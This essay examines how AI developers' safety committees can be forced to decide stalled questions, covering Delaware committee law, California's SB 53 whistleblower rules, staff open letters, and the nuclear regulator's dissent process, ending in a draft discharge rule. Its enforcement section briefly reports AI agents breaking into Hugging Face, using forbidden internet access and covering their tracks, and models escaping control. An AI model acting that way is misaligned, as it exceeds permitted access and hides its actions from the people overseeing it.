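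### How an employee would fare

A safety reviewer who works for the company would find the Oracle test much harder to pass. Strine wrote that it would have been easier to doubt the independence of a committee member without tenure, whom the university could remove without cause. Most American employees are in roughly that position.

| Possible influence | The professors on Oracle's committee | An employee on a safety committee |
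|---|---|---|
| Main job | At a university that could not dismiss them for their decision | At the company whose product is under review |
| Pay | $250 an hour for committee work, which they offered to give up if the court thought it compromised them | A salary, and often shares or options |
| Connection to the person concerned | A colleague and two donors | Often the employee's boss, or the boss's boss |

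A proposed stock-exchange rule that Strine quoted went further and defined independent directors to exclude all officers and employees. Salary and a reporting line put direct pressure on an employee, whereas the Oracle professors faced mostly social awkwardness. Shares give an employee a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but also a reason to want the next product released, especially if the employee hopes to sell them soon.

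The test also depends on what the committee has to decide. Strine thought it easier to refuse a boss permission for a future action than to make the company sue that boss. So an employee might be able to recommend against releasing a model but be unsuitable to investigate whether the chief executive ignored a warning about it. Staff also know far more about the model than most directors do, which is a good reason to have them advise on its release.

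It also matters who appoints the committee. Morris James' *Blue Bell Creameries*, a law firm's note on a 2019 case, explains that a general partner with a conflict of interest usually can't refer a claim against a limited partnership's management to a special litigation committee unless the partnership agreement already allows it. The ruling doesn't govern safety reviews at a corporation, but the same reasoning counts against letting a chief executive choose the people who review his decisions, as OpenAI's does with the Safety Advisory Group.

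### Whether the committees protect their colleagues

Some shareholders and academics complain that special litigation committees always try to dismiss the suits they receive. Krishnan, Solomon and Thomas tested this with 384 publicly available committee events from 1990 to 2015. In their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, they report consistent evidence of bias in favour of management.

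An earlier study, Myers's *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (2009), was more favorable to the committees. Myers examined companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that committees chose to pursue or settle claims much more often than scholars had thought. Most claims ended in a settlement, and the sums that companies recovered suggested that committees were not simply letting defendants off. Myers argued that the committees' record was a poor basis for doubting independent directors in general.

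These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 70 of 100 suits have merit and committees end 50 of the 100. The critics would be wrong that committees always dismiss, but the committees would still have ended at least 20 good suits. If only 30 had merit, ending 50 would look generous toward shareholders, because at least 20 suits without merit would continue. Nobody can measure bias from the dismissal rate without also knowing how many suits had merit, which is very hard to find out.

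A committee can also side with the shareholder. In a later Oracle case, one decided that a shareholder should be free to continue a suit. In a 2019 opinion published by Delaware Courts, the judge held that the shareholder must have access to the documents the committee had relied on, subject to legal privilege. A similar rule seems right for discharge, since a board that takes over a question from a slow committee will want the committee's papers. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023) reported that, after the trial, the court found that a prominent director with a minority stake had not controlled the company, so the committee's decision to let the suit continue did not mean that the claim was sound.

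Courts generally defer to a special litigation committee that has investigated diligently and in good faith, according to Financier Worldwide's *Special litigation committees* (2026). The cases most relevant to a frontier developer are probably Caremark claims, which accuse directors of failing in their duty to oversee the company. Shareholders could try one if an AI company's directors ignored a safety problem that later caused the company large losses. Directors began sending Caremark claims to special litigation committees once courts stopped dismissing all of them early. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* (2024) identifies Chou, a November 2023 ruling, as the first to consider how much deference a committee should get in such a case.

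### What changed in 2025

Delaware rewrote section 144 of its corporation law in 2025. The section protects certain deals between a company and its directors, officers or controlling shareholder if disinterested directors approve them. When most of the board has an interest in a deal, the deal gets this protection only if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves or recommends it.

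The new text also makes it harder to challenge a director's impartiality. If a company's shares trade on a national exchange and its board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, the law presumes that the director is disinterested. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut that presumption. It would have been a serious obstacle for the challengers in the Oracle case, where the committee had to prove its independence and many of the relevant facts emerged only after its report.

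But section 144 doesn't mention special litigation committees, so the burden from Zapata still seems to apply. A defendant might argue that dropping a lawsuit against a director is an "act" that the section covers. The new presumption would do little for employees anyway, because exchange rules generally don't treat them as independent and the section lists employment among the relationships that can compromise a director.

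### How a board takes a matter back

Taking a matter back from an ordinary committee is much simpler. The board can usually do it by passing a resolution, because the committee gets its authority from a board resolution or the bylaws. Under section 141, reproduced in Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. It can create committees of one or more directors and give them most of its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws. The 2025 amendments did not change section 141.

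This amounts to a power of discharge that is easy to use. On a board of nine, five directors normally make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three votes may be enough. Section 141 doesn't require a two-thirds vote or notice of the motion, as Robert's Rules might, but a company's bylaws can impose stricter requirements.

A special litigation committee is the exception. Zapata's board made its committee's decision final, and Oracle's gave its committee full authority to act without the other directors' approval. If the accused directors could take the suit back whenever they disliked the committee's direction, its independence would be worth little. Discharge is therefore a safeguard only when the parent body is at least as impartial as the committee. The same problem would arise if OpenAI's nonprofit board, which overlaps heavily with the company's, overruled its Safety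 and Security Committee.

One director alone can do much less. Section 141 gives a single director no right to put an item on the agenda or have it voted on, so whether they can do so depends on the bylaws and the chair. The director can raise the matter at a meeting and ask for their objection to be recorded in the minutes, which an officer has to keep. Section 220 also lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their role, which could help one find out whether a committee ever received a question.

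A lone director has one way to force a discussion. A board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so a single refusal makes the others meet before they act. This helps against a rushed release but not a stalled safeguard, because the board doesn't need consent to leave a safeguard undecided.

Employees don't have even these powers. Under section 141, only directors can sit on a board committee, so a staff group such as the Safety Advisory Group gets its authority from company policy. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees. This is reasonable because directors can't check everything themselves, but it gives them less reason to ask what a report leaves out. If a manager deletes a reviewer's objection before a report reaches the board, the protection still covers directors who didn't know about the objection.

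### No lawsuit, no judge

A judge can examine a special litigation committee because a shareholder has already sued. The suit puts the question on the public record and gives someone a reason to complain if progress stalls. In the Oracle case, it also let the shareholders' lawyers uncover ties that the committee's own report had left out.

An engineer whose proposed safeguard has stalled has no such forum. The company doesn't need a court's permission to take no action on the proposal, and no outsider can question the reviewers about their pay or their bosses. Shareholders might sue if the missing safeguard led to a disaster, but the case would be about the directors' conduct and the company's losses, and it would come too late for the people the safeguard was meant to protect.

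The burden of proof in Zapata is effective because the suit goes ahead if the committee fails to meet it, but a stalled safeguard does not go ahead by default.

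## What employees can force: California's SB 53 and open letters

Engineers whose safeguards have stalled can't vote on them or complain to a judge, but since January 2026 California law has entitled some engineers to a monthly update. The governor signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. Employees have also tried to force decisions by signing open letters. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used one to reverse their chief executive's dismissal within five days, but most other letters from AI workers have achieved much less.

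### Who can report what, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reserves its strongest protections for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a person who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who happens to find a problem while working on something else. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group.

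Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to prove it.

SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A developer can't forbid such a report by contract or punish the person who makes it. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

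Employees outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law covers every employee in the state but protects only reports of suspected violations of the law. An ordinary engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but can't identify a suspected violation has much less protection.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so employees' right to report a breach also covers breaches of that framework. A developer that promised in its framework to decide on every safety proposal within 30 days would break the law by taking longer, and could be fined up to $1 million. OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, contains no such promise.

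Many of the issues that can stall in a safety committee are also too minor to count as catastrophic risks under SB 53. Nobody could plausibly describe OpenAI's unreleased text watermark, or a missing age check, as one.

### A deadline for an answer, but not for a decision

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The main time limits in the law are these:

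| What the developer must do | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the state of the investigation and any action taken | Every month | The employee who made the report |
| Share the reports and its responses | At least once a quarter | Officers and directors |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
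| Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The Office of Emergency Services |

The first two duties achieve part of what a discharge rule would. With the monthly update, a manager can't simply ignore a report, and the quarterly one takes it to people who outrank the manager. Directors who have received a written warning will also find it harder to tell a court that they knew nothing.

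But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to vote or decide. A company could write "we are still investigating" every month for two years and comply with the letter of the law. When a committee misses its deadline, the club's members can discharge it more easily, but under SB 53 an employee gains no further power as the updates accumulate. The directors may also receive reports only once a quarter. If an employee files one the day after a batch goes out, the directors may not see it for three months, and the company could have released the model by then.

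If the report accuses an officer or director, the duty to share it doesn't apply to that person. The other directors must still receive it, so an accused chief executive can't use the exception to keep it from the board. However, the exception doesn't expressly forbid anyone to show the report to the person it accuses.

The law's fines don't cover a missed monthly update. An employee could sue instead, and a court can award legal fees if the employee wins, but someone who reported anonymously would probably have to give up their anonymity to sue.

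The protection against retaliation is stronger. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

### Enforcement in the first year

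When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a compulsory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law recognises four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents had tried to cover their tracks, so there was an argument that the fourth applied, but the state evidently did not accept it.

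Employees can report a danger before anyone is hurt. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using forbidden internet access in May could perhaps have used the protected channel, if they were covered employees and had understood how serious the problem was. There is no public sign that any of them used it.

Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how often employees have used the law. Employees' reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

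In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the Attorney General was then building an AI oversight programme, but no public case for SB 53 penalties seems to have followed by early December.

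California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material. If subpoenas can't get the state a full list of these cases, it may learn of some only through an employee's report.

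*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the general approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims. It also advises California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

### New York, Europe and OpenAI's own policy

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

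The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death. European whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, comes closest to requiring a company to answer an employee. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the employee what it has done or plans to do. It doesn't have to decide in the employee's favour, or even finish investigating.

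OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024 and published its Raising Concerns policy later that year. The company's governance framework lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints. But the framework sets no deadline for answering an employee who escalates something.

None of these rules lets employees act as a group. Ten people with the same worry can each send a report, but the reports after the first create no additional duties. Employees have to write a letter to show how many of them agree.

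### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and to promise never to build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people eventually signed, roughly one in twenty employees of Google's parent company. About a dozen resigned.

On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons. The employees got most of what they wanted, although Google finished the work it had agreed to do.

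The concession was fairly cheap. Google's head of cloud computing had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although internal emails predicted it would later be worth far more. The victory was also temporary, because Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. By then organising had become harder. A source told Fortune (2026) that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven.

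### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair, and he resigned. The following Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire both men to run a new AI group.

That day OpenAI's employees published a letter to the directors, threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and the two men returned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would come back under a new board, with Adam D'Angelo the only director to keep his seat.

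More than nine tenths of OpenAI's employees signed the letter, a share that would easily carry a petition in any assembly, but they weren't members of the board they were overruling. The board's job was to supervise the chief executive on behalf of OpenAI's mission, and the employees forced out most of the directors who had tried to do that.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. After the dismissal, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If the reports were right, staff heard a dramatic story from the two men and almost no explanation from the board. Many may have signed because they sincerely thought the directors had behaved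 recklessly.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the company fell apart.

Unusually, signing the letter pleased the boss. In the simple model of the House petition, the penalty for signing pushes the cut-off above 4.5. But if signing wins the favour of a chief executive who is likely to return, it brings a reward instead. A reward of 1 lowers the cut-off to 4, and people with ideals between 4 and 4.5 sign for a change they would slightly prefer not to have. So the 700 signatures probably overstated support for Altman, while the low counts on some House petitions understate support for a bill.

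Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In March 2024, the law firm that investigated for the new board found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, though the old board had acted within its powers. Altman rejoined the board. Any director now thinking of dismissing a popular chief executive has to consider that staff may leave too, whatever authority the company's documents give the board.

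### The right to warn

In June 2024 a much smaller group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, *Time*). Six of the 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism over safety, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

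Most of the letter's signers had already left their companies, so they had little work to withhold. But some of what they asked for later became law. SB 53's anonymous reporting channel resembles one of their demands, although reports go to the company's own officers and directors rather than an independent body. Luskin (2025) argued that the law's protections fell short, but credited it with recognising that AI employees need a secure way to report concerns. It is hard to say how much the letter influenced the legislature.

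### The letters of 2026

Three large staff letters appeared in the first seven months of 2026.

| Letter | Signers | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Refuse military use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Rivals of Anthropic pursued or expanded defence deals |
| Letter to Google's management | About 1,000 by May | Keep Google's AI out of military use | No reported change of policy by early May |
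| "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,000 across the leading AI companies | US support for an international effort to build ways of slowing AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in principle |

The first letter supported Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for those two purposes. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 early signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half of the signers giving their names. The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

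Employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over the dispute, its head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski. But the letter didn't stop other companies from seeking military work, as HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* shows.

The July letter had powerful signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Altman said the same week that companies might have to pace development, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. Both companies later paused some work, but OpenAI's pauses followed escapes by its own models, so it is hard to credit the letter.

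John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This is probably the best argument for letters that make no threat. An employee who privately favours a slowdown may assume that few colleagues agree, and will learn otherwise if a thousand of them sign.

### Why the threat to leave matters

An open letter can persuade undecided executives. If executives have already said no, staff can force them to agree only by making refusal worse for them than agreement, and the main thing staff can withhold is their work.

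Suppose 1,000 people sign a letter, 20 of them would really resign, and each resignation costs the company $2 million. Refusing the letter's demand would cost $40 million and cause some embarrassment. A sensible executive would give up a $9 million contract to avoid that, but not a product expected to earn billions. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning may explain why Google could yield over Maven and might not over a much larger defence business. The thousand signers at Google in 2026 were also well under 1% of its parent company's workforce.

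At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all employees threatened to leave, and the threat was credible because Microsoft was offering them jobs. Refusing their demands could have cost OpenAI most of its value. The board agreed, and most of the directors lost their seats, but the company lost very little.

Safety staff are rarely in that position. An employee trying to get a stalled safeguard adopted usually has no rival employer offering to hire the whole company. If a company's 30 safety researchers threaten to resign over a release, executives who see them as an obstacle may be happy to let them go, and the company would lose the people most likely to notice the next problem. An executive whom staff want to follow can also use their threat to resign against the board, as happened in 2023.

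### What deters signers

Members of Congress who sign a discharge petition publicly risk their party's anger. Employees risk their income.

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Even without such a promise, employees who hold shares have a reason to avoid publicity that could lower the price.

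Confidentiality rules are harder to assess, because AI companies have real secrets to protect. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had received a warning for sending directors a memo about poor security, and was later told that the memo was a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied firing him over his concerns.

Dismissal can be much worse for workers whose immigration status depends on their job. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for foreign engineers in the United States, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. It is hard to find well-documented cases of AI employees staying silent for this reason, but people who keep quiet out of fear are unlikely to tell a reporter. SB 53's temporary court orders could matter a lot to these workers, since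 a full trial would take far longer than 60 days.

Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins in April 2024 against its cloud contract with Israel. It said they had disrupted its offices, and occupying an executive's office is different from signing a letter. Still, colleagues could see that protesting might get them fired.

The most recent dispute began around the end of September 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter adopted. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information but did not publish the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

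Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally only, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group examining the attack. Talking to METR was his job, as he had been OpenAI's technical contact for it. Balesni gave a similar account. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, and said she had asked IT to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The public evidence is not enough to confirm or rule out the alleged retaliation.

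The dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. On 8 October the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked Altman later that month to protect whistleblowers.

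SB 53 might not help the three fired employees much. METR isn't a government authority or an employee's manager, so the law doesn't protect what they told METR. They would have a better case if they could show that raising concerns with their managers contributed to their firing, because OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. Signing a public letter doesn't count as a protected report either. At OpenAI alone, 394 employees signed the July letter, and their best protection was probably that the chief scientist had signed it too.

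## A discharge rule for a safety committee, drafted and tested

Open letters and whistleblower laws don't stop a company from keeping a safety question open indefinitely. But at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, an employee who thinks the agency has taken the wrong position on a technical question can make a senior manager review it and answer in writing. The NRC is a better model for an AI developer's discharge rule than a club or a legislature because, like an AI company, it is a hierarchy whose employees depend on their managers for pay and promotion.

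### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The NRC calls its procedure the differing professional opinion, or DPO. The rules below come from a July 2023 directive, NRC (2023). The agency shortened the timetable in March 2026.

An employee should first try to settle the disagreement informally. If that fails, they describe in writing the agency's position, their own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change its mind. They also rate the question's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Several employees can file together. The 2023 directive set these goals for what follows:

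| Step | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|
| A programme manager checks whether the filing qualifies | 10 |
| The programme manager tries to broker a quick agreement | 10 |
| The agency appoints a panel | 10 |
| The panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| A senior manager decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

That is 27 weeks, or about half a year.

The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the employee can supply. Its chair usually comes from another office and can never be the employee's boss or the boss's boss. No member should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can choose every member of the Safety Advisory Group.

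But the panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides, so the employee is asking a manager to accept that the manager's own office was wrong. An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, and the rest go to the commissioners. The goal for deciding an appeal was 77 business days.

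A manager who needs more than the 135 days must give reasons and a new schedule to the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme. But employees can appeal only after a decision, so if it is late they have to wait. The NRC has a written referral, a deadline, and somebody who will notice when it passes, but no motion to discharge.

When a case closes, the agency keeps the filing, the panel's report and the decision for 30 years and posts the outcome on an internal website for staff. The employee can ask for public release, but managers decide what to publish. An office that sends the commissioners a document must include the file on any DPO about it.

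DPOs cover only positions that the agency has already adopted. For drafts, the NRC has a separate non-concurrence process, in which an employee formally objects to a document before a manager signs it. According to an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), the manager could sign before the agency had finished evaluating the objection if there was a "compelling reason". This exception looks a lot like OpenAI's filibuster clause. Harrison recommended requiring the manager to coordinate with the Office of Enforcement before signing.

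### Who uses it, and what happens to them

Mike King, the NRC's executive director, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year. The low number of filings may mean that informal discussion settles nearly all disagreements, or that staff are afraid to file. The managers and staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it doesn't measure success.

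Figures on how often a DPO changes the agency's position are hard to find. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes worked, while the managers who ruled on those objections mostly worried about the time they took. The agency's tracking data confirmed that the processes were slow, but could not be used to test the complaints about biased or careless reviews.

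There is more evidence about retaliation, though much of it is poor. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a study of the subject. In a 2015 staff survey, about 62% of employees were willing to use one of the processes. About 15% were unwilling, and 82% of those feared negative consequences. About a third of all employees thought that using the processes harmed a career, and about half didn't know. The general climate had improved, with 77% thinking it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998.

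People who had filed were gloomier. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that 75% of those who answered a survey about non-concurrence said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. The NRC blacked out the equivalent figures for DPOs, but somebody leaked them to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, worked out that about nine people had answered a 2013 survey. Everyone who answered the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, though there may have been only one respondent.

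These are small, self-selected groups describing their own treatment. The agency's inspector general found in 2010 that several people had received lower ratings right after they objected, but could not show that the objections were the cause. A manager may also have had an honest reason for a low rating. Still, the fear seems real, and it persisted despite a written ban on reprisals and a formal process that the agency's leaders publicly praised. An AI developer should expect at least as much fear, since most of its employees have less job security than federal staff.

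In March 2026 the NRC cut its time goal for a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on how much the question matters for safety. Congress had told it to keep delays caused by dissent in proportion to the danger. Reviewers now work only on the review until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. According to Nuclear News, the agency had tried the new approach on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. Two cases are too few to show that harder questions will get a thorough review in a month. But freeing reviewers from other work is an obvious way to save time without lowering the standard, and an AI company could do the same now.

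A written record of dissent is also useful to outsiders. On 18 September 2026 Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, asked the NRC for every DPO and non-concurrence about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could ask for these files because the agency has a procedure that creates them. An AI company might have no equivalent records to give a legislator.

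### Designing the board and protecting the signers

There are already proposals for better review boards at AI companies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The paper sets out options for each and discusses how they affect the board's ability to reduce risk.

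A discharge rule belongs mainly under the fourth choice, and it addresses delay, which binding powers alone don't prevent. Suppose a company gives its ethics board a binding vote on every new safeguard but never requires the board to hold that vote. An executive who dislikes a safeguard can then get their way if the board is slow, even if its members would have approved the safeguard.

The first signer takes the largest risk, because they don't know whether anybody will join them. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes giving sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only when certain conditions are met. In the paper's main example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint that the intermediary will forward only if somebody else accuses the same person. The paper also discusses using escrows for corporate whistleblowing.

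An escrow suits a discharge petition particularly well because the intermediary would only have to count petitioners, who would all be asking for a decision on the same numbered question. With harassment reports, the intermediary has to decide whether the complaints match, because two people may describe the harassment differently.

### The draft rule

A developer could adopt something like this:

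1. Anyone who refers a safety question to a committee or a colleague enters it in a log that day, worded so that the answer can be yes or no. Eligible employees may log written proposals of their own, which then count as referred.
2. The entry names the person or committee that must report and sets a date, normally within 30 days. The reviewer may extend the date once, by up to 30 days, and must give written reasons.
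3. The entry states what happens in the meantime. If a release is on hold, it stays on hold until the reviewer has reported or the deciding body has voted to allow it.
4. Employees are eligible if their main work is testing models, building safeguards or investigating incidents. The deciding body keeps the list. A signature still counts if the company later moves or dismisses the signer.
5. If the date passes without a report, a quarter of the eligible employees may petition for a decision.
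6. An outside agent collects the signatures and reveals neither the names nor the number until the petition succeeds. The agent then gives the names to the deciding body and nobody else.
7. The deciding body is a committee of the board of directors. None of its members may be an employee or have taken part in the delay.
8. The deciding body votes within 14 days of receiving the petition, after it has read the reviewer's papers and heard from the reviewer. It may answer yes, answer no, or set one final date for the report, no more than 30 days away. If the reviewer misses that date, it must answer yes or no within another 14 days. It gives its reasons to the eligible employees.

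Several of these provisions are old. Robert's Rules also makes discharge easier when a committee has missed its date, and the reviewer's right to a hearing resembles the one Stanford gave to committee chairs. Allowing only one final date stops the directors themselves from delaying the question indefinitely.

The rule forces a decision but not a release. Ten employees could make the directors vote on an age check for a chatbot, but the directors could still vote against it. Ending a review does not release a model that is on hold. By contrast, OpenAI's filibuster clause allows the chief executive to stop waiting for the Safety Advisory Group and release the model himself. Under the draft, an executive who thought a review was taking too long would have to persuade the directors. The executive could still withdraw a dangerous model immediately, since provision 3 restricts only releases.

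The draft is weak on safeguards if the directors miss their own deadline. When the overdue vote is on a release, the release stays on hold, so the executives will press for a vote. A safeguard also stays on hold, but without the same pressure. A tougher version would put the safeguard into effect until the directors voted. This would be reasonable for something the company can easily switch on and off, like a watermark, but probably not for withdrawing a product that hospitals or schools already depend on.

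### An example with 40 employees

In this illustrative example, a developer has 40 eligible employees, so a petition needs ten signatures. On 1 March one of them logs a proposal for an age check. The committee must report by 31 March and doesn't. The petition opens on 1 April, gets its tenth signature on 9 April, and goes to the directors, who must vote by 23 April. The employee has an answer 53 days after making the proposal. The committee could extend its deadline by 30 days, and the directors could add up to 44 more by setting a final date, so the longest wait in this example is 127 days.

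Ten may sound like an easy target, but it depends heavily on how frightened people are. Suppose 24 of the 40 think the proposal has waited too long, and each of them has an even chance of signing. On average 12 will sign, and the petition will reach ten signatures about 85% of the time. If fear cuts each person's chance of signing to one in four, the average falls to six and the petition succeeds only about 5% of the time. (Both figures assume that people make up their minds independently, which colleagues who eat lunch together may not.)

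If the company lowered the threshold to five, the frightened group would succeed about three quarters of the time, but an eighth of the safety staff could summon the directors whenever a report was late. It seems better to keep the threshold at ten and make the staff less afraid.

Sealing the names should make people more willing to sign. Take an engineer who values a vote on the proposal at 2 units and expects to lose 1 unit if her name comes out. She thinks the petition has a one in four chance of success if she signs, and none if she doesn't. With an open list, her expected gain is 0.5 and her loss is a certain 1, so she doesn't sign. With a sealed list, her name comes out only if the petition succeeds, so her expected loss falls to 0.25 and she signs.

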